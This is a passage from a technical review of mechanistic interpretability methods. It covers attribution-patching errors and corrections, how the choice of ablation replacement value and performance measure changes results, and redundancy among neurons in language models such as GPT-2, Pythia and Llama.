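To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute all the scores, and average their absolute values. The procedure needs one backward pass per layer. It greatly improved the ranks of three badly underrated neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, such as two indirect routes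 that cancelled each other. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Important units may still be ranked low after either remedy. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of units as well, and compare the runs that include a given unit with those that don't. If effects roughly add, this gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any unit the ranking missed.

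### Correcting for curvature

The general size of the error follows from the Taylor expansion used for $h^2$. Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change in a unit's activation and let $H$, the Hessian, be the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

$$E = \Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

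If the curvature changes smoothly along the path, the remainder grows at most as the cube of the size of $\delta$. Adding the first term to the estimate gives their one-step correction. The correction needs only the vector $H\delta$, which a second backward pass computes, rather than the whole matrix $H$. On Pythia-410M, scoring all the units took 2.2 seconds per prompt with the correction and 0.8 seconds without it. A product computed for many units at once generally also contains terms for pairs of units, which are not part of the error formula for a single unit.

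For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \nabla M(a_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\, \delta \right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

The limit on the remainder shrinks with $K^2$, so doubling the number of steps should cut it to a quarter.

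The attention weight from the earlier example shows why several steps can be necessary. In both rows below, the match score falls by 10 and the true change in the weight is the same:

| Match score | Gradient estimate | One step | Five steps | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 to −2 | −0.003 | −0.020 | −0.950 | −0.880 |
| From 2 to −8 | −1.050 | −5.048 | −0.921 | −0.880 |

In the first row, one step barely helps because the curve is almost flat at the start. In the second row, one step makes a fairly good gradient estimate far worse, because the correction treats the strong curvature at the starting point as if it continued along the whole path. Five steps bring both estimates to within 8% of the true value.

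Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

For $h^2$ at $h = 1$, the score is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, which is exactly the error as a share of the estimate. For the two rows of the table, it is about 5 and 3.8. Both are far above 0.3, a threshold they recommend, although the gradient estimate is nearly useless in the first row and only 19% off in the second. For $\min(h, 1)$ at $h = 2$, the estimate is 0, and they set the score to infinity. The unit then counts as unreliable, but its correction is still 0.

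In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the units whose relative error was above 50%. It marked 40% of all units as unreliable, but only 36% of those had errors that large. The score did much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of units with the smallest effects. Calculating it requires the same second-order term as the one-step correction, so it saves little work if that correction is the only follow-up. It is more useful for deciding which units to correct with several steps or measure exactly.

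Their explanation of where the curvature arises is convincing for attention heads but less so for neurons. They argue that the error comes mainly from the response of later layers, not from the unit's own activation function. As evidence, they estimate the error for MLP neurons from the activation function's second derivative alone. These estimates have errors above 750% and a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature of the whole network. However, their formula leaves out the factor that converts a change in the neuron's activation into a change in the output. That factor differs from neuron to neuron, so the formula would do badly even if the activation function caused most of the error.

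Their own measurements suggest that the activation function causes much of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they changed a neuron's value before the activation function and 4% when they changed it afterwards, with the same layers above in both cases. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function because the response is then closer to linear. The error also depends on the unit's size. The median was 4% for attention heads and 45% for the whole residual stream, which agrees with Nanda's observation that the approximation is decent for head outputs and bad for the residual stream.

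### Fourteen models and tasks

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the greater-than task, it completes the end year of a war, given the start year. In factual recall, it completes a statement of fact. They made the contrasting prompts by swapping the names in the first task and replacing one token with a random one in the other two.

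Their main measure covers the five heads with the largest true effects. It is the average absolute error on those heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Task and model | Gradient estimate | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indirect object** | | | |
| GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
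| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| **Greater-than** | | | |
| GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| **Factual recall** | | | |
| Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

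Five steps brought the error down to between 3% and 7% on indirect objects in every model except Pythia-410M. In Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps left it only slightly below 22%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation changes too large for a single expansion, as in the second row of the attention example. The best figure in the table, 0.6%, may be unreliable because the greater-than task requires a two-digit number to be one token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers.

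Factual recall is the exception that matters most for research on stored knowledge. Its errors start at 42% to 69% and are still 32% to 64% after five steps. Integrated gradients with ten points per head does no better, leaving errors of 64% in Pythia-410M, 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 32% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

That agreement is odd, because integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On indirect objects in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35. So curvature may not be the whole problem. Part of the remaining error could come from abrupt changes that the points miss, or from a difference between what the gradients estimate and what the patching run measures.

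The correction looks much better on typical heads than on the most important ones. When Zhang and Wang zeroed heads in Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, one step lowered the median error across heads and prompts from 19% to 4%. In GPT-2 on indirect objects, it lowered the median from 13% to 2%. These results show that the method also works for zero ablation. But most heads in a model have little effect on any one answer, so a low median is weak evidence of accuracy on the few top-ranked heads, which a most-important-first test removes early.

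### Learning the errors from exact measurements

One can also correct the scores without knowing why they are wrong. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small number of units exactly, measure the error in their estimates for those units, and use those errors to adjust the remaining scores.

In the version for a single prompt, they make 256 exact measurements in each MLP layer, some on a sample of neurons spread across the range of scores and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. Within one prompt, many neurons' estimates err in the same direction, so they add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't replaced with a measurement. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with using the same computing time to measure more of the top-scored neurons.

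The sample has to be representative. When the team used the median error of only the top-scored neurons, the average error rose in eight of nine settings, evidently because neurons with large estimates have different errors from the rest.

How far the errors spread also depends on the task. Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons per layer. Measuring only the top-scored ones reduced the total error to 1% of the total effect after 32 measurements per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect objects and 5,664 for factual completion.

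The version for many prompts assumes that a unit's error tends to recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured some attention heads exactly on some prompts, then used each head's average error there to correct its estimated average effect on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with exact measurements for only 13% to 18% of the heads. An alternative that learned from estimates of curvature cut it by 46%. This fits the suspicion that curvature explains only part of the error on factual recall, although the models and the measure of error differ from those in the table.

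The learned correction can also make estimates worse. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the error of the average effects by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suggest selection bias as the cause, since they measured heads on the prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and the errors there may not be typical. The correction also requires exact measurements. Where it helped, it was projected to take between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much work as those measurements required.

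Choosing which units to measure exactly requires knowing the size of the errors in their estimates, and correcting those estimates also requires knowing the sign. Suppose a head's estimate is 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the other half. Its average error is zero, so no fixed correction would help, but the head is a good candidate for exact measurement on every prompt.

### Errors of size and errors of rank

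If every score were exactly twice the true effect, the ranking would still be perfect. A ranking test would not detect the error, and the error wouldn't affect the choice of which units to ablate. But tiny errors can change the order of units whose effects are nearly equal. The single-prompt correction that Zhang and colleagues use adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, and most units are unmeasured. This changes the sizes of those estimates but not their order, unless they are ranked by absolute value.

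Zhang and Wang found that gradient scores with larger errors sometimes ranked heads more accurately. They compared the rankings of all heads using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the top five heads had an average error of 52%, but τ was 0.72, the highest value among the tasks, which means the gradient scores put about 86% of pairs in the right order. For indirect objects in Pythia-410M, the average error for the top five heads was only 22%, but τ was 0.35, with about 68% of pairs in the right order. The one-step correction changed τ by at most 0.015 on any task.

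Gradient scores can still misplace an important head. In GPT-2, the head labelled L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) detects repeated names in the indirect-object task. Patching it has an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Its gradient estimate is only 0.174, which ranks it 27th, so ablating the top 20 heads by gradient score would miss it. Its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, about half of the true effect, and moves the head up to 12th. The correction also raises the overlap between the top 20 by score and the true top 20 from 95% to 100%.

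Rankings can also be useful when individual estimates are poor. Syed and colleagues scored edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another component's input. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the gradient scores explained only 27% of the variance in the activation-patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Yet on two of three tasks, their ranking was better than a much slower automated search at recovering circuits that researchers had mapped by hand. This suggests that the ranking finds relevant edges, though agreement with an earlier circuit doesn't directly test whether the ranking predicts damage.

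Syed and colleagues also reported a best-fit slope of 0.531 and took it to mean that gradient scores overstate effects about twofold. The slope is weak evidence for that. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects must have had nearly equal standard deviations, and the slope is low mainly because the correlation is weak. Syed and colleagues had better evidence from a few outlying edges, which they moved gradually from the normal to the patched activation. The effect levelled off along the way, so the initial gradient overstated it.

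Agreement can also vary greatly between models of the same kind. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions and compared gradient estimates with activation patching for attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements. In GR00T N1.7, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.946 and the rank correlation was 0.972. In π0.5, they were 0.089 and 0.097, so the estimates barely predicted the size or order of the true effects.

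Some of the worst errors in π0.5 came from reversing a direction in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right". For several layers, the gradient estimates were close to zero and slightly positive, while the measured effects were clearly negative. Without the directional instructions, the rank correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251, but the Pearson correlation rose only from 0.089 to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi read this as better agreement on order than on size, though 0.251 is still weak and was not statistically significant. In GR00T N1.7 the correlations were high, but neither kind would change if every estimate were too small by the same factor. They therefore support using the scores to rank layers, but not to predict how much damage an ablation would do.

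## How the method of removal and the measure of performance change the result

The damage from ablating a unit depends on the value that replaces its activation and on the measure of performance. Changing either can change which units appear to matter most, and so whether a score passes the ranking test.

### Replacement values

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on three quarters of inputs and 5 on the rest, so its average is 2. The activation goes straight to the output, and damage is the error in the output caused by replacing the activation.

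| Ablation | Replacement | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Resample | The activation on a random input, 1 or 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Peak | 1, the most common value | 4 | 1 |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | 3 (at 2) | 1 (at 1) |

None of the replacement values here depend on the current input, so every method removes the same information. Even so, the damage, measured as squared error, ranges from 3 to 7 across methods, and which constant is best depends on the measure of performance.

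Zero ablation shows the effect of deleting the unit, so it is the natural choice for pruning. Mean ablation keeps the unit's usual contribution and removes only the variation around it. Both can set the unit to a value it never takes, as they do here. Resampling uses a value the unit does take, but on a different input. Counterfactual ablation, or activation patching, removes only the difference in the unit's activation between two matched prompts.

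Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that ablation should measure how well a model could do a task without the component. In their account, a replacement can do harm through deletion, which removes information about the current input, and through spoofing, which adds misleading information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one or gives it conflicting signals that did not occur in training. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by using the constant with the lowest average loss. A random replacement that is independent of the input cannot do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants.

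"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares the methods on GPT-2's attention heads and MLPs, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% of the damage done by zero ablation, 18% of that done by resampling and 33% of that done by mean ablation. The paper argues that most of the damage from the older methods was therefore spoofing, meaning that the replacement values fed misleading information to later layers.

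The choice of ablation method also affected how good a known, hand-mapped circuit looked. Under the other methods, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-mapped one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better.

An optimal constant, like patching, can preserve whatever the test inputs have in common, so a unit that carries only this shared information will seem unimportant. Mean ablation has the same problem when the average is over the task's own prompts. Optimal ablation also needs a separate optimisation for each unit or set, which takes a lot of compute because even a small language model has tens of thousands of neurons.

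Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation. They suppose that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving away from this default adds noise. Their neurons are coordinates of attention heads' outputs, before the layer combines the heads. The table gives the results after they ablated a random half of these neurons:

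| Ablation | OPT 1.3B: loss | Mistral 7B: loss | Mistral 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 1.89 | 60.1% |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 | 51.3% |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 | 49.7% |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 | 48.0% |
| Resample | 4.26–4.89 | 4.52–5.88 | 17.9–27.0% |

Peak ablation did the least damage. Its advantage over mean ablation in loss is about as large as the variation between random selections, and its advantage in accuracy on Mistral is more than twice that variation. Most of the neurons have activations centred on zero, so peak, mean and zero ablation often replace them with nearly the same value. Resampling did far more damage, probably in part because the replacements came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. In an image classifier, peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable.

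### Agreement between methods

Zero and mean ablation usually give similar results when removing a set of units does a lot of damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much accuracy on a task dropped after removing the units important for that task or for another one. For attention heads and whole MLPs, the drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 in the main setting. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the score used to select them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%.

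*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* adds counterfactual ablation to the comparison. Under all three methods, ablating neurons selected for a domain in Qwen2.5-32B hurt performance in that domain more than ablating neurons selected for another. Counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy most, as expected when the replacement points towards a wrong answer.

Zero and mean ablation can give different results when average activations are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.988 between the two methods in five language models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were close to zero in the five models and often far from zero in GPT-2. Many ablation studies use GPT-2, where a ranking that predicts damage under zero ablation may not predict it under mean ablation.

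Mean ablation isn't always more reliable than zero ablation. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), its results varied more. But *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too harsh, and that a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the others were zeroed. The choice also affected a search for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads by the damage from ablating each alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

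Researchers can also vary the size of the change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) does this by treating ablation as a dose, and Antverg and Belinkov did it by shifting neurons.

### Unnatural states and retraining

Even real activation values can combine into an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of two activations that together always lie on or inside a circle centered at the origin. If the radius is 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that such patching can produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

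Moving activations outside the region is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that normal inputs never use. For example, a later neuron that computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1.5)$ outputs zero everywhere inside the circle, where $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 1.42. At (1, 1), the neuron outputs 0.5, and any effect this has on the model's output is an artefact of the intervention.

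Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways of this kind in four language models and checked which interventions relied on them. An intervention's distance from normal activations was a poor indicator of whether it relied on a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, interventions that produced the expected answer through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than those that used the model's own mechanism.

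In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons with values outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% when the search could not use the directions that normally carry the answer. The low rates are only partly reassuring for ablation, because the check can miss abnormal combinations of individually normal values, and the interventions were meant to change an answer, not to remove a unit.

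For input features, the best-known remedy is to retrain the model after removal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring fraction with an average colour, and train a classifier from scratch on the altered images. If the scores are good, this classifier should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels removed.

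The random control shows how large the distribution shift can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was 76.7% accurate on intact images. With a random 90% of pixels replaced, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining and to 63.5% with it. Most of the loss without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, not from a lack of usable information.

In a second test, only 4 of 16 features carried information, and the researchers removed features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

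Retraining takes a lot of compute. The full ROAR experiment used 540 modified image datasets and five training runs for each combination of dataset, scoring method and removal level. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have applied ROAR only at small scale for this reason. Retraining a large language model for each point on a damage curve would take far more compute.

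Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that they test a new model, not the one that produced the scores. Dalvi and colleagues did the same when they retrained their classifier. If two features carry the same information, the new model can use whichever remains, so accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

Removal can instead be part of the original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reconstruct text with some tokens masked. Masking an input token later therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on. This training doesn't cover setting an arbitrary neuron to zero.

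### Does the shock cancel?

Eswar and colleagues avoid retraining by relying on the shock to cancel between equal-sized sets from the two ends of a ranking. If the damage from removing a set is the loss of its function, $F$, plus a general shock, $C$, the gap between the top set $T$ and the bottom set $B$ is

$$D(T) - D(B) = [F(T) - F(B)] + [C(T) - C(B)]$$

The shock cancels only if the second bracket is zero.

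Li and Janson's results suggest that the shock from zeroing differs between components. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. If zeroing added the same shock to every component, their order would not change and the two correlations would be equal. These differences may average out over a large set of components, but not if the score tends to pick those with large shocks.

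Scores that favour large activations can have this bias, and a simple way to check is to run the test with both zero and mean ablation. Suppose one unit's activation is 5 on every input and another's is 0.1 on every input, so neither carries any information about the input. A score based on activation size could pass the test with zero ablation, because later layers may depend on the larger constant. Mean ablation leaves both activations unchanged, so ablating either unit does no damage.

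The result also depends on which layers the removed weights come from. Eswar and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients concentrate on early and middle layers, and scores based on weight size on later ones. They removed the 30% of weight rows that each score ranked lowest in Llama-3.1-8B, and compared this with removing the same number of random rows from each layer. With relevance propagation, perplexity was 830 for the chosen rows and 459 for the random ones, so within each layer the score did no better than chance at finding dispensable rows. With integrated gradients, removing the chosen rows did much less damage than removing random ones, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301.

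By comparison, removing the rows with the lowest average activation gave a perplexity of about 140,000. Removing rows from the right layers therefore accounts for much of the apparent advantage of the gradient-based scores when the lowest-scoring rows are removed. The figures don't separate shock from lost function in this layer effect, but either way it affects comparisons between sets from different layers. Layer-matched controls address this problem, though they don't match activation size.

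Subtracting perplexities creates a further difficulty. Because perplexity is exponential in the loss, a shock that adds 2 to both losses multiplies both perplexities, and the gap between them, by 7.4. An additive shock to the loss cancels only if one subtracts the losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities. This changes the order of the scores that Eswar and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B:

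| Score | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Gap in perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Average rank of relevance propagation and integrated gradients | 66 | 1,540,000 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 1.9 |
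| Weight size times activation | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 1.0 |

Measured by perplexity, the gap for integrated gradients is less than twice the gap for average activation, although removing the rows integrated gradients ranks lowest does far less damage than removing those average activation ranks lowest. The gap for integrated gradients is about five times as large as the gap for average activation when measured by loss. Relevance propagation also falls from first place to third when the measure changes from perplexity to loss.

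### Matching the score to the replacement

As the toy model showed, a score can fail when the test uses a different replacement from the one the score assumes. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much this matters in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model's wiring follows a map of real fly neurons, and it was trained to estimate motion in films. It has 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to ablate each one separately and measure its exact effect.

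Dhawan replaced each connection's current with zero, with its average during other films, or with its current during a contrasting stimulus. The scores were gradient estimates like those of attribution patching. The usual version estimates the effect of zeroing a connection, while the matched version also accounts for the replacement current.

The table gives average rank correlations between scores and exact effects in ten trained copies of the model. The two stimuli were an ordinary moving grating and a grating whose contrast reversed at each step, which made the model detect motion in the opposite direction.

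| Replacement assumed by the score | Actual replacement | Ordinary grating | Reversing grating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 |
| Zero | Mean | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 |

Under mean ablation, using the matched score instead of the mismatched one raised the correlation from 0.126 to 0.872 across both stimuli. A researcher who used the mismatched score could easily have concluded that gradient estimates don't work in this model.

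The mismatch did less harm when the goal was to find the most important connections. Of the 20 connections with the largest effects under mean ablation, about 10 were in the zero-based score's top 20 and about 13 were in the matched score's top 20. A test that removes only the top-ranked connections could therefore miss most of the harm from the mismatch.

Matched integrated gradients did worse than the simpler estimate, with correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 under mean ablation. Its integration path changes all 604 connections together, while the exact effects come from changing one connection at a time.

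Even the matched gradient estimate placed 72 of the 400 most important connections outside its top 40. Half of those 72 were inhibitory, meaning they suppress activity in the receiving cells. Since 43% to 46% of all the most important connections were inhibitory, the estimate was not detectably worse at finding inhibitory connections than others.

An earlier analysis had suggested a bias against inhibitory connections, which made up 56% to 63% of the connections missed. That analysis used zero-based scores and replaced each current with its average over the same film shown to the model, so the replacement still carried information about the film. A search using this replacement found 16 small sets of connections that seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour, but only 3 contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. Averages for mean ablation should therefore come from inputs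 outside the test.

### A misplaced zero in GPT-2

An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for ablating attention heads. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side, multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. Zeroing a head's slice removes that head only if it happens before this multiplication. The code zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards, when each coordinate already contained contributions from every head.

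Suppose two heads output one number each, and the matrix turns $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(h_1 + h_2,\ h_1 - h_2)$. Outputs of 1 and 2 then become (3, −1). Correctly removing the first head means setting $h_1$ to zero before the mixing, which gives (2, −2). Zeroing the first coordinate after the mixing instead gives (0, −1), which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

Huang compared correct and misplaced ablations on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In the test task, the model read four common words followed by the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The effects of the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five lists again had no overlap. Huang's corrected code includes automatic tests to check that only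 the intended head's slice changes.

Accuracy was a poor measure of damage in this experiment. Intact GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right, with an average log probability of −0.83 for the correct word, or a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log probability by 0.41 on average, which would reduce the probability to about 0.29. Accuracy wouldn't change as long as the correct word remained the most likely.

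On a second task, adding two numbers up to 20, GPT-2's accuracy was 0%, so no ablation could lower it. Log probability could still fall, and Huang's figures imply an average drop of about 0.27 when one of the same five heads was removed. This drop is hard to interpret because the model already couldn't add. It may have lost a general tendency to produce plausible numbers rather than any skill at addition.

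Huang chose the five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half, which guards against picking heads that seemed important only by chance. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974). On the second half, the five heads had an average damage of 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched 0.41. Huang removed one head at a time, so these averages don't show what removing all five together would do. Huang also used only zero ablation, so it's unclear how much of the damage was shock.

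The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was weaker. Removing them lowered log probability by 0.14 more on copying than on addition, and 7.8% of random draws would be expected to show a difference at least that large. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, removing the heads still did more damage than both controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.06, which random heads would match about 27% of the time. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.49 and no random draw matched it, so the failure to find specificity may be limited to GPT-2.

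## Why removing an important unit may do little damage

Removing units one at a time can miss damage that appears only when several are removed together. In the toy model's $\max(c, d)$, removing either unit alone causes at most 0.1 damage, but removing both causes 2.

Removing a unit that the model relies on can do little damage for at least three reasons. Another unit may duplicate it, as $d$ nearly duplicates $c$. Several units may together push towards the same answer more strongly than necessary, so the model can still give that answer without one of them. Or later units may change their output once the unit is gone and make up for part of the loss.

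A small example of voting is the output $\min(1, (e + f + g)/2)$, where $e$, $f$ and $g$ are all 1. Removing one of the three does no damage, but removing two lowers the output by 0.5, and removing all three lowers it by 1. The gradient for each unit is zero, so a gradient score and a single ablation both give each unit a score of zero.

Testing every set of units would reveal all such cases, but $n$ units have $2^n$ sets. The 144 attention heads of small GPT-2 have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets. Even testing only pairs of its 36,864 MLP neurons would require about 679 million tests.

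*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the joint damage from patching a set of units equals the sum of the single damages plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more units. For $c$ and $d$, the joint damage is 0.1 + 0 + 1.9 = 2, where 1.9 is the interaction term. Three units have four interaction terms, and measuring each unit alone reveals none of them.

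These terms can be large enough that removing more units does less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads in small GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, replacing their activations with those from prompts without a repeated name. Patching the 26 heads of the hand-mapped circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since patching them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been patched, they push the output towards the wrong name, so patching them as well raises the difference by 1.08.

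### Six neurons for the word after "an"

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of voting in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, scored MLP neurons by gradient times activation on ten million prompts and listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt. They then searched for "communities", groups of neurons that appear together on these lists far more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

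A community has to pass three tests on new prompts, within the same set of layers. Removing it must change the model's prediction substantially, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Removing the other MLP neurons in those layers must change the prediction little, with a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing the community and the other neurons together must cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Otherwise, the layers would not matter and any group could pass the second test. The last two tests leave in place a few "always-on" neurons, which score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

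One community makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". It includes six neurons spread over six layers, from layer 2 to layer 14. The team tested them on 8,000 prompts that end in "an":

| MLP neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

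Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. The six community neurons are therefore necessary as a group, and together with the four always-on neurons they are nearly sufficient within these layers. Removing the six alone did more damage than removing them along with about 86,000 others, which is another sign of strong interactions.

To see what each neuron contributes, Shilov and colleagues chose 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They switched off everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons, then tried all 64 subsets of the six:

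| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| The one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can restore most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it from the six does almost nothing. A score that ranked this neuron first would look wrong if that removal were the only test. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

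The other MLP neurons in these layers were already off, so they can't have compensated when one of the six was removed. But the six are in different layers, so removing an earlier one may have changed the activations of later ones. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons can replace one another, but not whether the remaining ones already contributed enough to the output or changed their activations after the removal.

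Other communities are much less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The method also leaves most predictions unexplained, since a community passed all three tests in at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts.

### Separate sets for the same fact

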